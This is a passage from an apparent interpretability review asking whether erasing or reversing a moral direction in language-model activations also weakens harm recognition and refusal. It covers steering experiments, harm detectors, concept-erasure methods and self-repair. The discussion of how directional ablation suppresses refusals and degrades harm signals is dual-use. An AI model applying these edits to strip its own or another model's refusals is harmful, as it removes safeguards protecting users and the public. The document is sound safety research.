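A later replication only partially supports the harmfulness result. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found that steering along a harm direction reversed the model's judgment in 33% of replies from Qwen2.5 14B and, at first, 23% from Llama 3.1 8B. When Reblitz-Richardson repeated the Llama test with edits of matched size and a random direction for comparison, the harm direction reversed no judgments and pushed replies toward "safe", so the paper's causal claim rests only on the Qwen result.

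### How separate the two directions are

The separation between harmfulness and refusal also depends on the layer. *HARC* (2026) measured both directions throughout Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B and found that they are tightly coupled in the middle layers and furthest apart in the late ones. Reversing the moral direction in the middle layers of Qwen2.5 7B improved grammar and price ratings, but if the moral direction overlaps with harmfulness there, the edit might also disturb refusal.

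*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found a clearer separation between harm and refusal in a multilingual model. The harm direction was nearly perpendicular to the change in activations that accompanies a refusal, with a cosine of at most 0.10 at every layer. The harm signal was weak and lay in the middle of the network, while the change that accompanied refusal grew in length from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18. This helps explain how the model could detect harm about equally well in different languages and still refuse unevenly.

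Part of the disagreement comes from how the directions are measured. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine of only 0.16 between the harm direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction from further downstream. When both directions came from the end of the request and from overlapping sets of prompts, the cosine was 0.977. Reblitz-Richardson treats the second figure as close to a tautology, because both directions are then computed by nearly the same subtraction.

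### A detector built on the harm signal

If a model represents a request as harmful even when it fails to refuse, its activations can be used to flag the request. Zhao and colleagues built a detector called Latent Guard that does this by checking whether the activation at the request's last token is closer to the harmful cluster or the harmless one. The software can then cut off the reply to a request classified as harmful, while the model should answer one classified as harmless even if it would otherwise have refused.

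Zhao and colleagues compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model that Meta trained to detect unsafe text. On one class of disguised harmful requests to Qwen2, Latent Guard was 75% accurate and Llama Guard 17.8%. The two were roughly comparable on the other tests, though Latent Guard was especially good at spotting false refusals. Zhao and colleagues also found that the internal harm signal Latent Guard relies on was largely unchanged after they trained a model to comply with harmful instructions.

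That robustness may not extend to a moral edit. Retraining changed how the model used its harm signal, but reversing a direction in the residual stream could change the signal itself. If it did, the model's refusals and a detector that reads its activations could fail together.

A direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts well may also be detecting something simpler than harm. In the exploratory report *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, Maruyama and Pace followed seven categories of harmful request through the training of Olmo 3 7B. They scored each direction by the probability that a random harmful prompt lies further along it than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance. The scores were above 0.9 near the start of training, when the model could hardly have learned anything about harm. When another model reworded the test prompts without changing their meaning, these early scores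 fell to about 0.6 to 0.8. The early directions had mostly been detecting vocabulary, which is the mistake the Python question is meant to expose. By the end of training, the scores on reworded prompts were high again, so the finished model seemed to represent more than vocabulary.

Harms also do not all share one direction. In the same experiment, violence, financial crime and drugs lay fairly close together, while privacy violations stayed well apart from them at every stage. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions may differ between categories of risk, whereas refusal directions are more consistent. *The refusal direction in LLMs is not about danger*, a minor dissenting analysis, suggests that a single harmfulness direction could be an artefact of confusing the style of a request with its content. An edit might therefore damage a model's response to one kind of harm but not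 another, and a test that used only violent requests would not detect damage to its responses to other harms.

### More than one moral direction

Moral value may be no simpler than harm. Moral foundations theory, from psychology, divides moral concerns into five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, which concerns purity and degradation. A rival theory holds that all moral judgments are based on perceived harm to someone. If models represented morality this way, the moral and harm directions might be almost the same, and removing one would remove the other.

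Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for the five foundations in 14 models, seven base models and their assistant versions. They used GPT-5 mini to expand a set of one-sentence scenarios written by psychologists to about 200 per foundation, and human experts checked the results. They also prepared about 200 scenarios in which someone breaks a social convention without doing anything immoral. For each foundation, they took the difference of means between its scenarios and the convention scenarios or, in other versions, the scenarios for the other foundations.

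The original scenarios describe violations, so the care direction separates cruelty from bad manners rather than cruelty from kindness. It may track whether a sentence concerns care more than whether anyone behaved well.

Yu and colleagues tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. At the best layer, every direction separated relevant posts from comparison posts in every base model, though often only slightly. For authority, the best-separated foundation, a relevant post outranked a comparison post 61% of the time in the median base model, against 50% by chance. In the weakest cases, the figure was a little above 55%. The moral structure appeared before assistant training, which strengthened it in some model families and weakened it in others.

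The directions for the five foundations fall most naturally into three groups: care, sanctity, and fairness together with loyalty and authority. This is fewer than the theory's five but more than a single scale of harm. Loyalty and authority nearly coincided in all 14 models. In the assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B, they were 0.07 standard deviations apart, while sanctity and authority were 0.82 apart. Sanctity stood apart from the others in 12 of the models, and fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12.

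Reblitz-Richardson similarly reports that foundation directions are partly shared and partly distinct. Their average cosines with one another ranged from 0.23 to 0.27, so they point partly the same way. Their largest shared component accounted for 38% of the variation, about twice the share for random directions, but most of the variation came from differences among the foundations.

Valence could explain part of the common component, since violations of every foundation tend to be unpleasant. To check, Yu and colleagues scored their scenarios with VADER, a rule-based sentiment program. The loyalty scenarios came out more positive than the conventions (+0.21 against +0.01) and the authority scenarios more negative (−0.19), so the researchers concluded that one shared negative direction was unlikely to explain the results. The check rules out a crude difference in wording but is less convincing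 about valence, because a betrayal can be painful to read about even if the sentence is full of words like "friend" and "team".

Yu and colleagues added or subtracted the directions at the final token while the models answered a questionnaire on moral values. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and moral foundation, the answers moved roughly in proportion to the strength of the edit. Adding a foundation's direction made the model endorse that foundation more, and subtracting it made the model endorse it less. The shifts were modest at strengths that left general knowledge intact. In the assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B, an edit a fifth as long as the average activation moved the score by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale.

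Steering along moral directions also changed the models' responses about broader personal values and their self-described politics. Loyalty, authority and sanctity were linked to conservatism, as they are in surveys of people. The tests did not include harmful requests, but they show that editing a moral direction can change answers to questions that never mention the moral issue.

Yu and colleagues then divided the directions more finely with sparse autoencoders, which express an activation as a sum of many narrow features. In Llama 3.1 8B, the features closest to the care direction included one for physical suffering and one for emotional distress. Steering with ten such features worked at least as well as steering with the whole direction in 17 of 20 comparisons. Illness can cause suffering and distress without a wrongdoer, so the care direction appears to contain some valence even though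 it is named after a moral foundation.

### What separates virtuous from harmful sentences

The examples Cho and colleagues print from their sets of good and bad deeds suggest what their moral direction contains. The good deeds include hiding a child from soldiers, carrying six strangers out of a burning building and gathering evidence to free a wrongly imprisoned man. The bad deeds include hacking a missile defence system, engineering a virus to attack an ethnic group and faking a video of a world leader declaring war.

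These sets differ in moral value, and the direction tracks it. Positions along the direction correlated with human ratings of 464 other moral scenarios. But one of those scenarios describes pushing an amputee in front of a train, which is wrong, horrible and harmful, so a correlation on such scenarios doesn't show which of these properties the direction represents. Cho and colleagues note that the direction may reflect several features.

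Harm is at least as prominent as wrongness in the printed examples. The bad deeds involve biological weapons, cyberattacks and political deepfakes, all subjects a model ought to refuse to help with, and most of the good deeds protect someone from injury or death. Nearly all the examples fall under the moral foundation of care, and no one breaks a promise or betrays a friend. The direction might therefore respond weakly to ordinary dishonesty, which could be one reason much of Qwen2.5 7B's moral judgment survived the reversal. The good and bad deeds also differ accidentally in their use of technology, since every printed bad deed uses advanced technology and none of the good ones does.

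Refusal is the notion that the direction is least likely to capture directly. The sentences are statements rather than requests, and Cho and colleagues read the activations at the end of the sentence. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, harmfulness appeared at the end of the user's text and refusal appeared afterward, at the template tokens. The direction is probably best described as a contrast between severe harm to people and protection from it, with moral value and valence mixed into both.

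A difference of means combines these properties in proportion to how much the two sets differ in each. Suppose moral value, valence and harm had perpendicular directions, and the good sentences averaged 6 higher than the bad ones in moral value, 5 higher in valence and 4 lower in harm. The "moral" direction would be (6, 5, −4) divided by its length, √77. Its cosine with the direction for moral value alone would be 6/√77, or 0.68. The table shows the effect of the two ablations on three invented activations, with readings in the order moral value, valence and harm.

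| Text | Before | Projecting out | Double ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A deed like those in the bad set | (−6, −5, 4) | (0, 0, 0) | (6, 5, −4) |
| A death from illness | (0, −5, 0) | (1.9, −3.4, −1.3) | (3.9, −1.8, −2.6) |
| A cheerful request for help with fraud | (−4, 3, 4) | (−2.1, 4.6, 2.7) | (−0.1, 6.2, 1.4) |

Double ablation makes the atrocity read as good, pleasant and safe. The fraud's harm reading falls only partway, from 4 to 1.4, because the fraud lacks the unpleasantness that the direction also measures. The death from illness gains a moral value it did not have before. The damage to harm recognition would therefore vary between requests, and could be worst for those that resemble the sentences used to find the direction.

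Cho and colleagues did not compare their direction with a harmfulness direction, so how much the two overlap is unknown. The closest measurement is reassuring. Reblitz-Richardson found that only a fraction of 0.18 of the harm direction in GPT-OSS 20B lay within the space spanned by several moral directions, although chance would give about 0.04. But those moral directions came from contrasting moral text with neutral text, and a direction that contrasts rescues with engineered viruses may well lie closer to the harm direction.

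## What else is lost when a concept is erased

The argument that editing the moral direction weakens safety has four premises:

1. The edit changes the moral component of the model's activations.
2. The signal by which the model recognises harm overlaps with that component.
3. Refusal depends on the harm signal.
4. The model does not compensate for the change.

If all four are true, the edit will weaken some refusals. The first is true by construction at the edited layer, and the edited Qwen2.5 7B gave worse moral ratings, which shows that the edit also affected the model's answers. The second and fourth concern how removing one kind of information affects the rest. Researchers working on concept erasure have studied this for years, mostly with gender as the concept.

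### How much the harm reading changes

Suppose a later layer measures harm along a fixed unit direction u, so that its reading of an activation h is u·h. Projecting out the moral direction v replaces h with h − (v·h)v, and the reading becomes

u·h − (u·v)(v·h)

Removing the moral direction v from an activation h changes the reading along another direction u by −(u·v)(v·h). The size of the change is the cosine between the two directions multiplied by the activation's moral score, v·h. Double ablation changes the reading by twice as much.

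For example, suppose the moral direction is v = (1, 0), with good deeds scoring positive, and the harm direction is u = (−0.3, 0.954), so the harm score rises slightly as the moral score falls. A harmful request has the activation (−4, 3), and a harmless one has (1, 0).

| Edit | Harmful request | Its harm reading | Harmless request | Its harm reading | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (−4, 3) | 4.06 | (1, 0) | −0.30 | 4.36 |
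| Projecting out | (0, 3) | 2.86 | (0, 0) | 0 | 2.86 |
| Double ablation | (4, 3) | 1.66 | (−1, 0) | 0.30 | 1.36 |

Although the cosine is only −0.3, projecting out v removes a third of the gap, and double ablation removes more than two thirds. If the model refused whenever the reading exceeded 2, it would still refuse the harmful request after the projection but comply after double ablation.

A much smaller cosine can reduce the gap just as much if the moral scores are far enough apart. At a cosine of −0.1, two requests whose moral scores differ by 15 lose the same 1.5 from their gap. Texts like those used to define v should show large differences in moral score, because v is the difference between the means of two sets of texts, and the sets lie apart along that direction. A cosine of magnitude 0.1 is also about eight times the typical value for two unrelated directions in OLMo 3, which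 Reblitz-Richardson puts at 0.012.

The edit can raise harm readings as well as lower them. If a cheerful request for help with fraud has a moral score of +2, projecting out v raises its harm reading by 0.6. If a user confesses to an old lie and the activation is (−4, 0), the reading falls from 1.2 to 0, which makes a false refusal less likely. The same edit could therefore reduce false refusals and weaken justified ones, and an average over all requests might show no change.

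The cosine for the moral direction in *Value Entanglement* is unknown, but Reblitz-Richardson's results limit it for other moral directions. The fraction of 0.18 found in GPT-OSS 20B is a ratio of lengths, so no single direction in that moral space has a cosine above 0.18 with the harm direction. In smaller models trained on the output of reasoning models, the fraction was 0.11. At 0.18, the gap in the example would shrink by 0.9 under single ablation and 1.8 under double, which is a moderate loss.

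The way researchers build directions can also produce low cosines. *The Pain Axis* (2026) compared directions for pain with directions for fear and negative emotion. Its main method gave cosines between 0.06 and 0.21, but the values depended on how the directions were built. The paper concludes that pain shares a substantial component with the other unpleasant states. Subtracting that component leaves little measured overlap. Researchers built the moral direction without this subtraction, so it still contains any shared unpleasantness.

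Directions for different moral foundations overlap more than matched non-moral directions do. In OLMo 2 1B, *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) found an average cosine of 0.26 among six foundations and 0.013 among six matched non-moral directions. Projecting out one foundation would thus change the scores for the others by about a quarter of the removed foundation's score. If the overlap comes from valence, harm directions probably overlap with the moral ones too. The paper proposes a control that could settle whether valence is the source, using matched sentences that differ in valence but not in morality, but leaves it for later work.

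### Making a concept unreadable

Early attempts to remove gender from word vectors projected out one direction or a few, chosen by hand. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, argued that this left gender readable along many others. Their method, iterative nullspace projection, finds the directions automatically:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept.
2. Project out the direction that the classifier uses.
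3. Train a new classifier on what is left, and repeat until no classifier does better than guessing.

Ravfogel and colleagues repeatedly edited word vectors to remove gender, using the 7,500 most male-associated and 7,500 most female-associated words in a vocabulary of 150,000. A linear classifier could tell the two groups apart perfectly before the edit and scored 49.3% after 35 rounds. The researchers concluded that gender occupied dozens to hundreds of directions.

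That number may reflect the method more than it reflects gender. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) obtained comparable protection from one projection along the difference of means, and it disturbed the neighbourhoods of unrelated words less. *LEACE* (2023) explains why one projection can be enough. Its central theorem is that a trained linear classifier does no better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same mean. A linear classifier's average score for a class equals its score for the class mean, so when the means are equal, the average scores are too, and using the activation cannot improve on a constant guess. Projecting out the difference between two means makes them equal.

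The theorem implies that, after a single ablation of the moral direction, a linear classifier trained at the edited layer on the 48 good and 48 bad sentences could do no better than guess. If moral ratings still hardly change, the remaining moral information must lie in sentences other than those 96, in a form that linear classifiers cannot detect, or in what later layers recompute. Cho and colleagues suggest that morality may be "more redundantly or strongly represented". Double ablation does not meet the theorem's condition because it swaps the two means instead of making them equal.

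Many edits make the means equal, and LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that moves the activations least on average. For a concept with two classes it is

h − [dᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / dᵀΣ⁻¹d] d

Here d is the difference between the class means, μ is the mean of all activations, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together. LEACE and directional ablation both subtract a multiple of d from an activation. But LEACE measures distance from the mean instead of from zero, which removes the offset problem, and it leaves in place variation along d that other coordinates can predict.

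How much else is lost depends heavily on the erasure method. *LEACE* removed part of speech, such as noun or verb, from every layer of LLaMA 7B and measured how well the model still predicted text, in bits per byte, where lower is better. The score was 0.69 before the edit and did not change when the same number of random directions was removed. It rose to 1.73 with LEACE and to 3.24 with spectral attribute removal (SAL), which also equalises the means but ignores how the coordinates vary together. Guessing from word frequencies alone would score 2.90. Both methods erased the same concept, so the extra 1.51 bits under SAL are damage to something else. Iterative nullspace projection was cruder still. On the same concept in BERT, an older language model, 20 rounds removed 360 dimensions without fully erasing it, while LEACE removed 17.

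LEACE makes the smallest change that erases the concept, but its formula does not include any term for harm. It moves activations along d, so it alters any fixed harm reading for which u·d is not zero.

### Why correlated concepts suffer

Even careful erasure of a concept does some damage to any concept correlated with it. Suppose 90% of the bad deeds in a collection are dangerous, but only 10% of the good ones are. A perfectly accurate harm score, 1 for dangerous deeds and 0 for safe ones, averages 0.9 over the bad deeds and 0.1 over the good ones. After morality is erased, every linear score must have the same average over both groups, so no linear score can be perfectly accurate.

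He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove the general version in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. After one of two correlated concepts is linearly erased, any linear score that still carries information about the other must treat cases differently according to the erased concept. In this example, a danger score would have to rate dangerous bad deeds lower than dangerous good ones, or safe bad deeds lower than safe good ones.

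The correlation also affects the direction itself, because a difference of means includes whatever else differs between the two sets. With these percentages, the "moral" difference would include four fifths of the difference between dangerous and safe deeds.

He and colleagues measured this loss on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. They tested how well collapsed lungs could be detected before and after erasing the concept of a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. Before the edit, a linear detector ranked a random image with a collapsed lung above a random image without one 90.7% of the time. After LEACE erased the tube concept, this fell to 73.1%, where 50% is chance.

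The loss fell mostly on typical cases. Comparisons between an image with a tube and one without accounted for 73% of it. Collapsed lungs had been easier to detect in patients with a tube, but after the edit they were harder to detect than in untreated patients. If morality and harm behave in the same way, erasing morality would most reduce a model's ability to distinguish requests that are both wicked and dangerous from requests that are neither, which one would expect to be the easiest to get right.

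The loss is much smaller when concepts are weakly correlated. He and colleagues repeated the experiment with 85 pairs of facial attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones, in four image models. The corresponding part of the loss averaged 0.011 to 0.014, compared with 0.128 for the X-rays. In the most strongly correlated third of the pairs, it averaged 0.031 to 0.039. The damage from a moral edit should therefore depend heavily on the sentences used to find the direction. The examples printed in *Value Entanglement* contrast severe harm with protection from it, which is close to the worst case.

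The nearest equivalent in a language model is an experiment by Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*. They wanted to remove gender stereotypes, such as that a plumber is a man, but keep facts about gender, such as that a waitress is a woman. They gave Llama models prompts such as "the plumber wanted that" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. In Llama 3 8B, each additional unit on a stereotype scale multiplied the odds of "he" by 3.98. LEACE reduced this factor to 0.88, close to the neutral value of 1. The table shows the same factor for the facts, which should have stayed high.

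| Model | No edit | LEACE | SAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.71 | 12.14 | 5.90 |
| Llama 2 13B | 20.2 | 16.32 | 4.81 |
| Llama 3 8B | 19.02 | 7.68 | 3.50 |

The edit achieved its purpose in all three models but also weakened related knowledge in each. The size of this side effect varied a great deal, even between similar models, so a good result in one model is only weak evidence of a good result in another.

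Tests on unrelated concepts can miss such damage, as work on image generators shows. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) reports that after one method erased "cat" from Stable Diffusion, the share of generated cats that an automatic classifier recognised fell from 100% to 14%. Recognition also fell for animals that were not targets, from 84% to 42% for panthers and from 94% to 75% for lynxes. It fell by only 6 points for tigers, and the classifier still recognised every house and hot air balloon. The control ratings in the moral experiment, such as animal sizes, are similarly unrelated to the erased concept, so they could stay accurate even if the edit damaged harm recognition, which is more closely related to it.

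Erasure can also help, as it did with grammar. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) erased the language of a document from the vectors that a search system compares. This made it easier to find the matching summary of a Swiss court case in another language in every test except one, where the score was already perfect. Language was irrelevant to the match, just as morality is irrelevant to grammar. But the paper warns that erasure may remove information that other tasks need, so it adds tests from other domains.

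### What an edit leaves behind

Linear erasure leaves a good deal of information in place. After 35 rounds of nullspace projection had reduced linear classifiers to chance accuracy, a small neural network still recovered the gender of a word with 85.0% accuracy. In the facial images, linear classifiers scored exactly 0.5 on the data that LEACE used and about 0.54 to 0.55 on new images, while small neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90. The layers of a language model are also nonlinear, so they might use traces that a linear test cannot detect.

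Nonlinear classifiers can also still detect the correlated concept. A neural network detected collapsed lungs almost as well after the erasure as before, scoring 0.897 instead of 0.918. By itself, this result suggests that removing a moral direction could leave a harm signal nearly intact.

But He and colleagues trained that network on the edited vectors, so it could learn where the remaining information lay. When someone edits a language model's activations at run time, the later layers still read the directions they learned in training. The difference is greatest for double ablation, which destroys no information but does the most damage when the later layers cannot adapt. In the example above, the gap along the old harm direction (−0.3, 0.954) falls from 4.36 to 1.36. A network trained on the edited vectors could use (0.3, 0.954) instead and recover the full 4.36.

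Retraining can also bring back what the edit was meant to remove. *LEACE* erased gender from BERT's vectors for short biographies and tested a classifier that predicts each person's profession from those vectors. Before the classifier was retrained, the erasure lowered its accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3% and a measure of its unequal treatment of men and women from 0.198 to 0.084. After retraining on the edited vectors, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the inequality measure also rose, to 0.158. Fine-tuning a model after a moral edit might likewise restore both its harm recognition and its grammar bias.

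Traces of an erased concept can also survive within subgroups. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that gender may still be readable among the nurses in a set of biographies even when it is unreadable across the whole set. On the X-rays, a neural network could still detect which patients had a tube when the comparison was limited to patients with the same diagnosis, with a score of 0.771. Moral content could likewise survive among harmful requests even if no linear classifier could find it across all requests.

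Image generators have an equivalent problem. A prompt that never names the erased concept can still evoke it through related words, such as "jockey", "saddle" and "racetrack". *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) calls this indirect recovery and treats it as one side of concept entanglement, with damage to neighbouring concepts as the other.

Stronger erasure methods try to remove nonlinear traces of a concept, but they have to balance removal against usefulness. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) trains separate models that place different emphasis on making the result independent of the concept. It then trains new classifiers to measure how much of the concept can still be recovered and how much performance on the main task remains. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical edit can hide a concept from every nonlinear classifier without damage, unless we know in detail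 how the data was generated.

### Does the model compensate?

The fourth premise would fail if other parts of the model made up for the lost signal. This sometimes happens, and is called self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that disabling one attention layer caused another to compensate, even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the effect for single attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, across many later layers and on ordinary text, though the repair was imperfect and noisy.

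Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a simpler explanation. They studied four models that judged statements true or false. In each, they found one or two neurons that accounted for much of the verdict and set their activation to different doses of the normal signal. A dose of +1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 sets it midway between its values for a true and a false statement, and −1 sets it to its value for the opposite statement. They then measured what later components contributed to the verdict.

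Within that range, a component's contribution followed a straight line:

contribution = baseline + γ × dose

Of 81 components, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, which Ahmad and colleagues call counterweights. A counterweight already pushes against the verdict in the unedited model, and it pushes less as the signal weakens. This drop in opposition looks like a backup switching on. The other 16 were relays, whose support weakens along with the signal.

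On this scale, projecting out a direction corresponds to a dose of 0 and double ablation to −1, provided that zero is the neutral point. Because the response is linear, a counterweight weakens twice as much under double ablation as under projection, but the signal also changes twice as much, so the protection is no better in proportion. The protection was also incomplete, since reversing the key neurons still cut the models' verdict margin by 53% to 57% when every later component was free to respond.

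Compensation also depends on what is removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) studied three attention heads with known backups. Removing those heads exposed the backups with a score of about 0.94, where 0.5 is chance. When the paper instead removed other sets of three heads, with equal damage to the task, the score was only 0.40. A model that recovers from one edit may therefore fail to recover from another that does equal damage. Nobody has tested recovery from the loss of a harm signal.

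Neighbouring layers also offset each other in unedited models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, including Gemma, Mistral and Qwen2, each layer partly reverses the previous layer's output. The cosine between the two outputs was typically between −0.3 and −0.15. The reversal grew roughly in proportion to the previous layer's output, and Patrawala and colleagues think this may be why steering often requires very large additions. A layer might partly undo a moral edit in the same way. But the layers corrected some parts of the space and reinforced others, and it is unknown whether they correct or reinforce the moral direction.

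These findings carry over only partly to directional ablation. Disabling a neuron or an attention head leaves its inputs in the residual stream, where other components can still read them. Cho and colleagues edited the stream itself at every token, so all later layers received the altered version. Those layers could compensate only by recomputing the signal from what remained, such as the other features of the word "bomb". This seems to happen with other concepts. To keep a concept out of the whole model, *LEACE* had to erase it at each layer in turn, fitting each eraser to activations already altered by the earlier erasers.

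Rescaling is another possible form of compensation. Each layer normalises the activation's length before using it, so if projecting out v shortens the activation, normalisation enlarges what is left, including the rest of the harm signal. Double ablation preserves the length, so it doesn't cause this enlargement. The effect is probably small, since a single direction usually accounts for little of an activation's length. Ahmad and colleagues attributed at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to rescaling.

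Compensation was incomplete in the moral experiment. If later layers had fully restored the original moral signal, the moral ratings would not have worsened and the grammar ratings would not have improved. To preserve refusal, later layers would have to restore the harm signal without restoring the moral interference with grammar ratings. That is possible if the two depend on different components, but none of these studies observed repair that specific.

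### Readable is not the same as used

A model's harm reading can shrink without reducing its refusals. *LEACE* erased part-of-speech information from BERT at one layer at a time. This had little effect on the model's predictions up to layer 8 and the largest effect at layer 11, although linear classifiers read part of speech best in earlier layers. Likewise, the gap of 4.36 in the worked example measures how well one direction separates harmful from harmless requests, and shrinking that gap affects refusal only if refusal depends on that direction.

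## What a model reads when it decides to refuse

The third premise is that refusal depends on the harm signal. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) showed that removing one direction from a chat model's activations suppresses most of its refusals and has little effect on its other abilities. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) found that the same kind of edit worked less reliably in four reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. The edit also typically lowered these models' scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5–30%.

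These results show how to stop a model from refusing, but they don't show what information it relies on when it does refuse. If refusals depend on a narrow signal for harm, a developer might suppress other moral content and lose few refusals, but the same edit could weaken many if they depend on the model's moral knowledge in general.

Reblitz-Richardson tried to tell these possibilities apart, mainly in OLMo-3 7B, an open model whose developers also publish versions saved during training.

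### Early moral knowledge, late refusals

A subspace contains every point that can be reached by combining a few directions, as a sheet of paper contains every combination of up–down and left–right. Reblitz-Richardson built a moral subspace from three collections of text: stories about right and wrong choices, fables, and short everyday statements. Each collection gave one direction, the difference of means between its moral and neutral texts. For example, a moral text might describe a driver who stops to help a fallen cyclist, and the matching neutral text a driver who slows down behind a cyclist.

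The moral subspace forms early in OLMo-3's pretraining, the phase in which a model learns to predict text. Its cosine similarity with the fully trained version was already 0.869 after 1,000 steps and reached 0.999 by the end. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example replies, then rotated the subspace by about 40 degrees, and later stages of training did not rotate it further.

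Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the refusal signal, by contrast, is built largely from scratch after pretraining. The finished model's refusal direction has a cosine of only 0.155 with the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests in the base model. That is about twice what matched random directions reach, but it did not grow over 13 checkpoints late in pretraining.

The comparison is a slightly flawed test of refusal because a base model has had no refusal training. A direction computed from harmful and harmless requests in such a model is probably closer to a harm direction than to a refusal direction. The low cosine might therefore show only that harm and refusal have different directions, which Zhao and colleagues had already found.

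Other work, however, supports a late origin. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) examined successive versions of a smaller model, OLMo 2 1B. The base version hardly refused anything, and its supposed refusal direction had almost no effect. After supervised fine-tuning, the corresponding direction controlled refusal. Labunets traced this direction partly to the repetitive openings of training refusals, such as "I'm sorry". Fine-tuning on refusals with more varied first words made refusal less dependent on a single direction. Du (2025) reports in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* that the direction for truthfulness is very similar in base and finished models, while the direction for refusal differs.

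Refusal can form late and still depend on morality, because a mechanism that forms late can use knowledge that formed early. Measuring angles doesn't show whether it does. Reblitz-Richardson read the refusal direction at the template token just before the model's answer, where the activations vary along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions. In the text of the request, the activations varied along more than 30 in the three models measured there.

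The usual test of overlap fails in such a narrow space. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) checked the test in OLMo-3 by measuring how much of each moral direction lay within the span of the other two. The fractions should have been high, but they were 0.40 to 0.47, while random directions could reach 0.557. If the test can't distinguish a moral direction from a random one at this token, a low score for refusal there doesn't show that refusal is free of moral content.

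### Swapping activations between matched requests

Interchange patching tests what a decision depends on by swapping activations between two runs of a model. Reblitz-Richardson used pairs of requests with similar wording but opposite moral status, such as asking for help embezzling an employer's money and asking for help managing it honestly.

1. Run the model on both requests and record the activations.
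2. Replace the activations from one request with those from the other, and measure how far the model moves along the refusal direction.
3. Repeat the swap, but replace only the part that lies along the first k moral directions.
4. Divide the second movement by the first.

If h₁ and h₂ are the two activations and P keeps only the chosen moral part, the partial swap produces

h₁ + P(h₂ − h₁)

and the transfer is

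R(k) = movement after the partial swap / movement after the full swap

A transfer of 0 means the moral part has no influence on the reading, and 1 means it accounts for the whole effect. Reblitz-Richardson calculated a second transfer for moral judgment, using the direction that separates activations before an approving answer from those before a disapproving one. This test used up to 16 moral directions, again taken from differences between moral and neutral texts and added in order of how much variation they explained.

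| Moral directions swapped | Judgment transfer | Refusal transfer | 95% interval for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.01 to 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.14 to 0.48 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.11 to 0.40 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.13 to 0.41 |

Judgment transfer keeps rising as the swap includes more moral content, but refusal transfer levels off after three directions. This leaves about 76% of refusal's causal input outside the moral subspace. Swapping random directions has almost no effect on either kind of transfer.

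Swapping along a single harm direction gave a refusal transfer of 0.33, at least as much as swapping along all 16 moral directions together. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that OLMo-3's refusals depend only on the part of its moral content that concerns harm. The rest is available, since the judgment reading responds to it, but it has little effect on refusal.

The evidence that refusal does not depend on most moral content is stronger than the evidence that it depends on harm. A harm transfer of 0.33 leaves two thirds of the effect unexplained. The rest may come partly from other kinds of harm, since harms do not all share one direction, or from features of the wording. The third premise therefore has only partial support for OLMo-3.

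The paper also says that harm accounts for almost all of the moral subspace's effect on refusal, because the two swaps had nearly equal effects in the first 23 pairs (−0.0261 for harm and −0.0282 for the moral subspace). But most of the harm direction lies outside the moral subspace, so similar sizes don't show that the effects are the same. When Reblitz-Richardson removed harm from the moral subspace, the remainder had an effect of −0.0133, nearly half that of the full subspace. That effect is too small for the experiment to detect reliably, so it is unclear how much non-harm moral content influences refusal.

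### How firm the OLMo result is

The table combines 23 original pairs of requests with 19 from a replication. The refusal transfer with all 16 directions was 0.27 in the first group and 0.20 in the second. The low plateau therefore appeared in both groups, although the new pairs were too few to be conclusive on their own. The judgment figures came from the same pairs throughout, so the replication tested only refusal.

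The most important contrast, between judgment and refusal, is still uncertain. Reblitz-Richardson found that the moral subspace reproduced more of the full effect for judgment than for refusal, by 0.21, but the 95% interval ran from −0.07 to 0.39, so the two could be equal. Reblitz-Richardson had predicted that 42 pairs would be too few and estimates that about 140 would settle the question.

The interpretation also changed during the project. With 11 pairs, the result seemed to show that refusal depended on features outside the moral subspace. With 23 pairs and a better comparison, it showed only that refusal depended on the moral subspace less than judgment did. The sweep over different numbers of directions then led to the conclusion about harm. Reblitz-Richardson documents these changes and preregistered the analysis plans, but is the sole author, and no outside group has replicated the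 work.

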